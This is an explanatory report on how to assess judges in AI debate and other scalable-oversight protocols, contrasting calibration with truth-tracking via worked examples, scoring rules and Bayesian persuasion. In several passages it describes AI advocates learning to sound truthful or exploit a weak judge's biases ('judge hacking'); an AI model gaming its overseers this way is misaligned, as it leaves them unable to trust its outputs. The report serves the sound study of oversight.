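# Calibration and truth-tracking in the judges of AI debate and other oversight protocols

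## What a calibrated judge is and what a truth-tracking judge is

AI debate is a procedure for checking the answers of AI systems that know more than whoever is checking them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) described as the problem of giving an AI system good feedback on work that the person giving the feedback can neither do nor check.

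All such methods end with a ruling by the weaker party, so they depend heavily on how good a judge that party is. A good judge may be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, or truth-tracking, meaning its rulings depend on what is true. These two properties need not go together, though people tend to assume they do.

### Why a weaker judge rules on stronger systems

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, sorts tasks by what they demand of the rater. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. A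 third kind of task produces answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find without help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives examples of this kind: a solution to a graduate-level physics problem, a literature review that would take days to check, and a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

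Irving and colleagues proposed having a second, equally strong system look for the flaws. They drew an analogy to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, the first copy can answer that, and at the end of the game the novice only has to count the score. The hope is that arguments work the same way. This depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

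### How a debate and a consultancy run

In the original proposal, both agents see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the judge's opinion may flip at every step, the debate continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

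Michael and colleagues at New York University ran debates on questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Most of the debaters were members of the university's debate team, standing in for capable future AI systems. Before reading any argument, the judge wrote down a credence, meaning a probability for each of the two answers. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotations, highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. On each turn the judge could ask questions or comment, and then revised the credence. The judge could then accept a small penalty for another round or stop, which made the current credence the decision.

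Other groups run debates differently. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate for a fixed three rounds, with both sides writing at once. In an interactive version, the judge could comment after each round. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a looser design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic is free to agree or disagree with it, and the judge then rules on whether the solution is correct.

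Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent adds anything. In consultancy, a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent to reply. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits so that judges could read as much argument per round as in a debate. Elasky and colleagues objected that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. In their version, the consultant defends the solution it produced.

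A judge produces a verdict, which is the answer it picks, and a credence in that verdict. The format of the credence varies. Judges in the New York experiment divided 100 per cent between the two answers. The judge of Arnesen and colleagues named a winner and a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. With only two answers these formats are equivalent, since 80 per cent for one is 20 per cent for the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected a verdict and a confidence rating both before and after the debate, on a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). This rating is a rougher measure of credence, because a judge that picks an answer and writes 30 presumably does not mean that the answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, or it would have picked the other one.

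### Three invented judges

A judge is calibrated on a set of claims if its stated credences match how often those claims are true. For example, of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent, 80 per cent are true. Calibration is a property of the judge's record, so a single verdict cannot establish it.

In the rest of this report, a judge tracks the truth if it is more likely to accept a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Establishing this, like establishing calibration, requires a record of the judge's decisions. A calibration check compares the judge's stated probabilities with the outcomes, while a truth-tracking check compares how often the judge accepted true claims with how often it accepted false ones.

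Suppose three judges each rule on 1,000 claims. Judges A and B see sets in which 500 of the claims are true. Judge A gives every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and tosses a coin when it has to give a verdict. Judge B rules correctly on 80 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, and always says it is 99 per cent sure of its verdict. Judge C sees a set in which 700 of the claims are true, and it accepts every claim with 70 per cent confidence.

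| Judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts that are right | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| B | 99% | 80% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are worthless. Judge C's verdicts are worthless too, though this is harder to notice because 70 per cent looks like a respectable score. That score comes entirely from the base rate, the share of claims in the set that are true. Anyone who knew the base rate would learn nothing from hearing that C had accepted a claim, because C accepts false claims as readily as true ones. If C judged in the same way on a set in which 40 per cent of the claims were true, it would be right 40 per cent of the time and badly overconfident.

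Judge B is miscalibrated by 19 points, but it is the only one of the three worth listening to. Its overconfidence would expose anyone who took the 99 per cent at face value to risks they did not know about. However, a person who has seen B's record can read each "99" as "80" and lose nothing. This kind of correction cannot help with A or C, because they give the same response to every claim (a coin toss in A's case), and relabelling that response will not separate true claims from false ones.

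These are caricatures, but judges in the experiments resembled each of them. The New York judges resembled A before they had read any arguments. They had never seen the stories, which were fiction, and in 91 per cent of debates their opening credence was between 45 and 55 per cent, which is about as well calibrated as a person with no information can be. The same effect can make a protocol look better than it is. When Michael and colleagues counted the credences from every turn, the gap between judges' confidence and how often they were right was smallest in debates between AIs, apparently because judges of those debates often answered between 50 and 60 per cent. Yet judges were right in 78 per cent of those debates, compared with 84 per cent of the debates between people.

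GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, most closely resembles Judge B. Khan and colleagues found it a fairly accurate judge of debates, but when Arnesen and colleagues later asked it directly for probabilities, its answers were overconfident.

A milder form of judge C appears wherever a model judge faces a lone consultant. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael put the figure for the model judge in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments at something like 90 per cent. A judge that accepts nine claims in ten when half are true can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, and Khan and colleagues measured 54 per cent for consultancy with model judges. Elasky and colleagues declined to use accuracy as their main measure because it rewards a judge that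 defaults to one verdict. The strongest model in their coding experiments solved about 74 per cent of the problems on its own, so a judge that endorsed all of that model's solutions would have scored about 74 per cent without reading any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar distinction in the theory of group decisions. It separates being right more often than not overall from the stronger condition of being right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Judge C easily meets the weaker condition but fails the stronger one because it gets every false claim wrong. The stronger condition is also stricter than truth-tracking. A very cautious judge that accepted 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones would fail it because it rejects most true claims, but its acceptance of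 a claim would still be useful evidence that the claim is true.

### Two senses of "tracking the truth"

So far truth-tracking has meant a statistical fact about many claims. In philosophy the phrase usually refers to a property of a single belief, which Robert Nozick described in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) as part of a theory of knowledge. In Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of that work, a person's true belief tracks the truth when the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Both conditions are counterfactual, since they depend on what would have happened in situations close to the actual one. The first is the important one for a judge, which should not have accepted the claim in those situations if the claim had been false.

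In one of Nozick's examples, a man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and his being in the tank is part of what causes it, but it is not knowledge, because the operators could have given him any belief they liked. A judge that an advocate could talk into anything is in much the same position when the advocate happens to be arguing for the truth.

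The counterfactual needs some care. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020), a paper critical of Nozick's theory, retells his case of a grandmother who sees her grandson running about and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and lied to her, so she would have believed the same thing. Yet surely she knows that he is well. Nozick's repair was to hold the method fixed: if the boy had been ill and she had *looked at him*, she would have noticed. Barrington replied that the theory doesn't settle how narrowly to describe the method. If it is described as watching him zip around, the evidence can't vary with his health, so no belief formed that way could pass the test.

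That objection applies to oversight. If the judge's method is "reading this particular transcript", then the judge would have reached the same verdict whether the claim was true or false, since the words on the page are the same. The method has to be described more broadly, such as "reading whatever the debaters write about this question". But then the verdict the judge would have reached had the claim been false depends on what the debaters would have written, and so depends on them as much as on the judge.

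Replacing the counterfactuals with frequencies might avoid these problems. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush did roughly this. She required a probability above 95 per cent of believing a claim if it is true, and likewise of not believing it if it is false, with both read as conditional probabilities. Arló-Costa (2006), in a review that shares the title of her book, *Tracking Truth*, called the substitution a "change of theme" because conditional probabilities do not obey the same logic as counterfactuals. The difference matters little for a thermometer, since the weather does not adapt to the instrument, but it can matter for a judge because advocates can adapt to the judge.

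In the New York consultancies, judges chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when an AI consultant (GPT-4, in 2023) argued for the wrong answer, but only 60 per cent of the time when a skilled human did. The questions were of the same kind and the judges came from much the same pool, though data collection was not uniform across the conditions. Each figure therefore measures the judges' ability to reject falsehoods only against consultants of a particular skill. A judge who expected to repeat the 87 per cent against more skilled consultants would have been overconfident. Khan and colleagues found a similar trend, with judges becoming less accurate as consultants' arguments were selected for persuasiveness. Training AI systems to win a judge's approval applies that kind of selection on a much larger scale, and Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" when the systems learn to exploit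 a judge's biases.

An experimenter can't make a true claim false and rerun the session. The closest test is to assign the same consultant the other answer to the same question, as Khan and colleagues did, and see whether the judge accepts that too. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to provide this check during the argument. If there had been no quick way to get a passport, Bob could not have defended Bali, and the judge would have chosen Alaska. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the opponent makes the verdict track the facts in something like Nozick's sense, even when the judge knows nothing about passports. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters, unlike more persuasive consultants, made judges more accurate, but they tested this only on reading comprehension, with debaters who could quote from the story.

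Judges A and C show that calibration alone does not make a judge's verdict informative about the world. A good record of separating true claims from false ones is a much better indication, but the judge earned that record against particular advocates, and it may not hold against later ones who have studied the judge.

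## When a verdict counts as evidence: the probability theory

Whether a judge's acceptance of a claim is evidence for it depends on how often the judge accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones. Bayes' rule shows how these two rates combine. Once a judge has accepted a claim, the probability that the claim is true is

P(true | accepts) = P(accepts | true) × P(true) / P(accepts),

where the upright bar means "given that". The same equation holds with "false" in place of "true". Dividing the equation for "true" by the equation for "false" cancels P(accepts) and leaves

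P(true | accepts) / P(false | accepts) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(accepts | true) / P(accepts | false)].

When a judge accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true equal the odds before the verdict multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge is to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change and the verdict is not evidence, however confident the judge sounded. If the ratio is above 1, the acceptance is evidence for the claim, and if it is below 1, the acceptance is evidence against it.

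Judge B accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4. Judge A flips a coin, so it accepts half of the true claims and half of the false ones, and judge C accepts everything. Both have a ratio of 1. Rejections have their own ratio, which for B is 20 over 80, or one quarter. A judge's acceptances and rejections can differ a good deal in strength as evidence. The very cautious judge that accepts 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones also has a ratio of 4 when it accepts, so its acceptance is as strong as B's. Its rejection is much weaker evidence than B's, because it rejects 60 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, a ratio of two thirds.

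A similar rough calculation is possible for model judges facing a lone consultant. If the judges in Khan and colleagues' study accepted about 90 per cent of the consultants' claims, half of which were true, and were right 54 per cent of the time, they must have accepted about 94 per cent of the true claims and 86 per cent of the false ones. An acceptance then had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, making it very weak evidence that the claim was true. A rejection more than doubled the odds that the claim was false, but rejections were rare.

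The probability that an accepted claim is true depends on both the likelihood ratio and the share of claims in the set that are true. If half are true, B's acceptance moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. If only a tenth are true, the same acceptance moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 per cent. If nine tenths are true, the result is 97 per cent.

### Measuring discrimination and calibration

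Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medical statistics, where it arises with diagnostic tests. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false claims it rejects. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, combined the two into a single number for comparing imperfect tests. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims at equal rates (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). Judge B has a J of 0.6, and judges A and C have a J of 0. A judge with a negative J does worse than chance, because it accepts false claims at a higher rate than true ones. Swapping the labels makes such a test useful, as explained in *Binary diagnostic tests*, a biostatistics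 course text, but someone must first discover that they need swapping.

J is the difference between a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is their quotient, so the two measures can rank judges differently. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6, as does a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3 from the first judge and 7 from the second. Someone who will act only on acceptances, and would be seriously harmed by a false one, should prefer the second judge.

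Both measures treat the verdict as a yes or no. When a judge gives credences, an experimenter can set a threshold and count claims above it as accepted. A stricter threshold admits fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false ones at each threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Judges A and C have an area of 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, while B has 0.8. The area depends only on the order of the credences, so B would keep its 0.8 if it gave 51 per cent wherever it now gives 99.

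Measures of calibration depend on the numbers themselves. Suppose a judge has ruled on N claims and used a limited set of credences. Let n be the number of claims that received a particular credence p, and let f be the share of those claims that turned out to be true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = sum over all credences of (n / N) × |f − p|,

the average gap between what the judge stated and what happened. If the judge uses a different number every time, experimenters group nearby credences into bins and use each bin's average for p. Judges A and C have an ECE of 0. Judge B's is 0.19, since its 99s come true 80 per cent of the time, and its rejections, which amount to a 1 per cent credence in the claim, are of claims that are true 20 per cent of the time.

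### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the mean squared gap between credence and outcome, is sensitive to both properties. The outcome counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. In the notation above, with b for the base rate, they are

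reliability = sum of (n / N) × (f − p)²

resolution = sum of (n / N) × (f − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

and the Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Reliability is a squared version of the ECE, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of true claims at each credence differs from the share in the whole set. If claims are true equally often whether the judge gives them a credence of 90% or 20%, its resolution is 0, however confident it sounds. Uncertainty depends only on the set of claims and is greatest when half of them are true.

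Judge B's reliability is 0.19 squared, or 0.0361. The claims it accepts are true 80 per cent of the time, and the claims it rejects are true 20 per cent of the time. Both rates are 30 points from the base rate of 50 per cent, so its resolution is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Its score is 0.0361 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1961, and judge A's is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

| Judge | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Youden's J | ROC area | ECE | Brier score |
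|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.1961 |
| B, with 99 read as 80 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |

Judge C's score of 0.21 is nearly as good as B's, but only because C judged an easier set. With 70 per cent of the claims true, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which accounts for all of C's score. On a set in which 90 per cent of the claims were true, a judge that always said 90 per cent would score 0.09, much better than B. Brier scores from sets with different base rates are therefore comparable only after subtracting the uncertainty.

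All of this extends beyond squared errors. The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the score under any proper scoring rule splits into one part for calibration and one for the information in the forecasts.

### What relabelling can repair

If we read B's 99 per cent as 80 per cent and its 1 per cent as 20 per cent, reliability falls to 0, resolution stays at 0.09 and the score improves from 0.1961 to 0.16. Replacing A's 50 per cent with any other number c gives a worse score, 0.25 + (c − 0.5)². Sorting A's claims by how the coin fell doesn't help either, since about half the claims in each group are true.

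Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the decomposition is just this comparison. Reliability is the issued score minus the score after relabelling, which for B is 0.1961 − 0.16. Resolution is the score from always quoting the base rate minus the score after relabelling, or 0.25 − 0.16. Relabelling can recover only the loss caused by a judge misstating its confidence. The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert likewise advise meteorologists that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

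Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 75 per cent before each rainy day and 25 per cent before each dry one is miscalibrated by 25 points, yet has a better Brier score of 0.0625. Anyone who notices the pattern in the second forecaster's record can turn those forecasts into perfect ones.

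In these examples the correction uses hindsight, because the true frequencies are known only once the record is complete. Foster and Hart's main result is that hindsight is unnecessary in the long run. Their procedure replaces each number the forecaster states with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster stated that number. They prove that over a long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part, even if an adversary chooses the weather. For judge B, the procedure would soon replace each 99 with something near 80. But it needs the outcomes, so an overseer who never finds out which of the judge's past verdicts were right cannot use it. With a short record the correction will also look better than it is, because, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns, the sample decomposition overstates what recalibration can achieve.

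### Why a calibrated record is weak evidence of knowledge

If anyone with feedback can become calibrated, a calibrated record does not say much about expertise. Statisticians arrived at this conclusion in stages.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, obeys the laws of probability, and learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next. The days to be checked can be picked by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as taking all days on which the forecast was near 30 per cent. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability one to the frequency of rain matching the average forecast over an endless run of such days. The theorem concerns what forecasters expect of themselves, and Dawid regarded it as an embarrassment for the theory. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and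 no sensible one is certain of being an exception, but a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must rule out being miscalibrated, whatever the record shows. A judge's own assurance that its credences are sound should therefore not reassure an overseer. Dawid also noted that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, since a forecaster could achieve it by always quoting the long-run frequency, as Judge C does.

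Quoting the base rate requires knowing it, but Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without that knowledge. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be badly miscalibrated, because Nature can choose rain whenever the rule gives a probability below 50 per cent and sun whenever it gives 50 or more. But a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, on any sequence of outcomes.

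Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, outline a short proof that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing any meteorology. Suppose first that Nature commits to a random procedure and the forecaster knows it. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and state it, rounded to the nearest value on a fine scale, and in the long run the observed frequencies will be close to the stated chances. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games allows the order to be reversed. If the forecaster has a good answer to every procedure once it is known, then a single randomised strategy does well against all of them, including procedures the forecaster knows nothing about. A calibration test therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is ignorant of meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities.

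Stricter tests of the same kind do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, with a forecast of 50 per cent every day. The forecast passes overall, on odd days and on even days, but fails on the days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. Requiring calibration on many such subsets at once does not help, because randomised schemes can meet any list of requirements that a computer could check. Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test reaches a decision after finitely many rounds, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities would almost always pass it, then a forecaster with no knowledge can almost always pass it too.

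These results are less of a problem for AI judges than they might seem. The randomising strategy needs to see each outcome before the next forecast, and a judge in an oversight protocol usually never learns whether it was right. Sandroni's theorem also covers only tests that are fair to honest forecasters of unpredictable events. A test that requires a Brier score well below 0.25 is unfair in this sense, because nobody can pass it when forecasting a fair coin. That unfairness is harmless in oversight, because a claim about whether a program contains a bug already has an answer, and a judge that reports 50 per cent because it honestly has no idea is no more useful than one that reports 50 per cent as a bluff. Foster and Hart accordingly recommend testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

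*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) compares calibrated forecasters by how refined they are. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second's forecasts by adding random noise to the first's. For example, suppose a calibrated judge says 90 per cent for half of the claims and 10 per cent for the rest. Swapping its answers at random one time in eight, and relabelling them 80 and 20, produces another calibrated judge, like the relabelled B. No amount of noise will turn the 80s back into 90s that are right 90 per cent of the time. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined one says only 0 or 100 and is always right.

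DeGroot and Fienberg's equations imply that, for a calibrated judge, the likelihood ratio of a stated credence is the odds the judge states divided by the odds at the base rate. When C states 70 per cent on a set where 70 per cent of claims are true, the two odds are equal and the ratio is 1. If C stated 90 per cent and were still calibrated, the ratio would be 9 divided by 2.33, or nearly 4. A calibrated judge is uninformative only if it always states the base rate, so once a judge is known to be calibrated, the spread of its credences shows how informative it is.

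Refinement does not rank every pair of judges. Suppose a judge D rules on the same 1,000 claims as B. D is certain and correct about 400 of them, and says 50 per cent for the other 600, half of which are true. If D tosses a coin for those 600, it is right 70 per cent of the time overall, compared with 80 for B, so adding noise to D's answers could not reproduce B's. Adding noise to B's answers could not reproduce D's either, because B has no group of claims on which it is always right. D has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 for the relabelled B, even though its verdicts are less accurate. Foster and Hart found a similar conflict between scoring rules. They give an example of two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on squared errors but worse on a different proper score. Which judge is more informative can depend on what one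 wants to do with the information.

### What each use of a verdict needs

The simplest use of a verdict is as a label, for example to choose which of two answers to keep or which outputs to mark as good in training data. Labels need discrimination, but the overseer can discard the judge's confidence. Judge B would be adequate for this use, and D would perform less well. The discrimination required depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If only a tenth of the submitted answers are correct, more than two thirds of those B accepts will be wrong.

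A probability quoted in a safety argument needs to be calibrated as well. Suppose a developer's case for deploying a system rests on five independent claims, each of which B has accepted with 99 per cent confidence. A reader who trusts those figures will calculate a 95 per cent chance that all five are true. If B's acceptances are right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 33 per cent. Calibration cannot replace discrimination, because a judge that knew nothing about the claims could be calibrated by reporting the base rate every time. The probability also has to be calibrated for claims like the ones in the argument. B's corrected figure of 80 per cent was right for a set in which half the claims were true, but it would be far too high if most of the claims that developers put forward were false.

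To defer doubtful cases to a person or a more expensive check, an overseer needs credences that rank cases by reliability. B separates true claims from false ones fairly well, but it is useless for deferral because it is equally confident in every verdict, so the overseer can't tell which fifth of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. D is ideal because the overseer can accept its 400 certain rulings without an error and send the other 600 elsewhere. For deferral, the relevant ROC area measures how well confidence separates the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and B scores 0.5.

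Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 75 per cent of questions correctly. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an ROC area of 0.71, a value they considered typical of published measurements. To cut the error rate from 25 per cent to 5 by withholding the least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones. With an area of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 per cent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Good calibration did not reduce this loss, because right and wrong answers often had the same confidence.

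The numbers need not be calibrated to rank cases, because changing them without changing their order leaves the same cases at the bottom. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers directly when its confidence signals are high and searches for evidence when they are not. Wang and colleagues set the cut-offs from the distribution of the signals, which does not require the signals to be probabilities. They also report that combining the signals gave an ECE of 12.91 percentage points on one set of scientific claims, compared with 23.53 when they asked the model how sure it was. The lower error helps anyone who reads the numbers as probabilities, but it does not by itself show that the system searches for evidence on the right claims.

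### Whether an outsider needs calibration

The best argument for calibration is that it helps people who know nothing about the judge. They can't weigh a bare "accept", because it might come from a judge with a likelihood ratio of 100 or from judge C. But they can accept a calibrated credence "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg put it.

Foster and Hart's work on decisions strengthens the argument. Suppose that someone loses 10 by re-checking an accepted claim and 100 by relying on a false one. Someone who believes B's 99 per cent expects to lose 1 by relying on the claim, and skips the check. The real expected loss is 20, so this person loses 10 more per claim, on average, than someone who always re-checks the claims B accepts. Foster and Hart prove that this avoidable loss, averaged over all the decisions, is exactly the calibration part of the score, computed with the losses of the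 decision in question. If the forecasts are calibrated, the avoidable loss disappears in the long run for every decision with bounded stakes. People with different stakes could all act on the same number without asking where it came from, and none of them would have done better by consistently treating 80 per cent as some other number. They might still do badly. For example, a person acting on judge A's calibrated 50 per cent would re-check everything, as they would have done without a judge.

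The outsider can, however, estimate the judge's error rates separately by giving it claims with known answers and counting how many true and how many false ones it accepts. These rates give the likelihood ratio. If the judge's credences vary, the outsider can do the count for each credence. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that users should adjust a poorly calibrated forecaster's statements in this way, reading 30 per cent as 20 per cent if the event has occurred on 20 per cent of the occasions when the forecaster said 30. Taking a judge's credences at face value requires the same kind of record, because the outsider or someone else must have checked that the judge is calibrated.

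I think the reply succeeds wherever such a record exists.

Correcting a judge's credences at the source is convenient when many people will read them, but a reader who has the judge's test record can make the correction alone. The record also holds up better when the base rate of true claims changes. If the judge still treats true and false claims as it did in the test, its likelihood ratio stays the same, whereas its credences become miscalibrated unless it adjusts them. Harder claims or more skilful advocates can change the likelihood ratio too.

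## Calibrated judges and advocates who choose what to show

A judge's likelihood ratio depends partly on the advocates, because they choose much of what the judge sees. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how much a self-interested advocate can gain from that choice when the judge reasons perfectly. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions.

### The prosecutor's investigation

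The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor wants. The prosecutor gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law he must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

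With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the investigation settled every case, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants and always be right. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7.

Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them. It also incriminates 300 of the 700 innocent defendants, or 3/7, and clears the other 400. The likelihood ratio of an incriminating result is therefore 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3, which raises the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1. This is a probability of 50 per cent, just enough to convict. Because the investigation never clears a guilty defendant, anyone it clears is certainly innocent.

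| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 300 | 300 | 50% | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 400 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty. Out of 1,000 defendants, she correctly convicts 300 and correctly acquits 400, so 70 per cent of her verdicts are right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Yet she is perfectly calibrated, because half of the defendants she considers 50 per cent likely to be guilty are guilty, and none of those she considers certainly innocent are.

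Her verdicts even track the truth. She convicts every guilty defendant and 43 per cent of innocent ones, so her Youden's J is 0.57, close to judge B's 0.6. She also learns something about the defendants, since the investigation improves her Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. But this doesn't help her decide, because the prosecutor leaves her either certain of innocence, when she would have acquitted anyway, or exactly indifferent between the two verdicts.

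If the investigation were designed to produce more convictions by incriminating half of the innocent defendants, an incriminating result would mean only a 46 per cent chance of guilt (300 out of 650), so the judge would acquit everyone.

### What a single adviser controls

The judge's credences after the investigation, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her credence before it. Here, 0.6 × 50 per cent plus 0.4 × 0 per cent is 30 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit the judge's rationality places on the adviser. For any set of credences with the right average, some investigation produces it.

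Calibration therefore prevents the adviser from misleading the judge on average. If some results make her more confident of guilt, others must make her less confident. But the adviser decides how much she learns and in which cases her confidence drops. For the prosecutor, it drops for defendants she would have acquitted anyway, so he loses no convictions.

The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the base rate of guilt divided by the credence at which the judge convicts, or 0.3 / 0.5. A stricter judge makes him provide better evidence. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who gives more weight to the loss from convicting an innocent person than to the gain from a correct verdict, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. If that loss is twice the gain, and she loses nothing by wrongly acquitting, she convicts only when her credence in guilt is at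 least 75 per cent. The prosecutor can then get at most 400 convictions, 100 of them of innocent people, and 90 per cent of her verdicts are right.

How much a calibrated judge learns also depends on the adviser's interests. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can commission a study for a calibrated politician who wants the best policy. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the best one and a fixed target. The lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything if the best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less.

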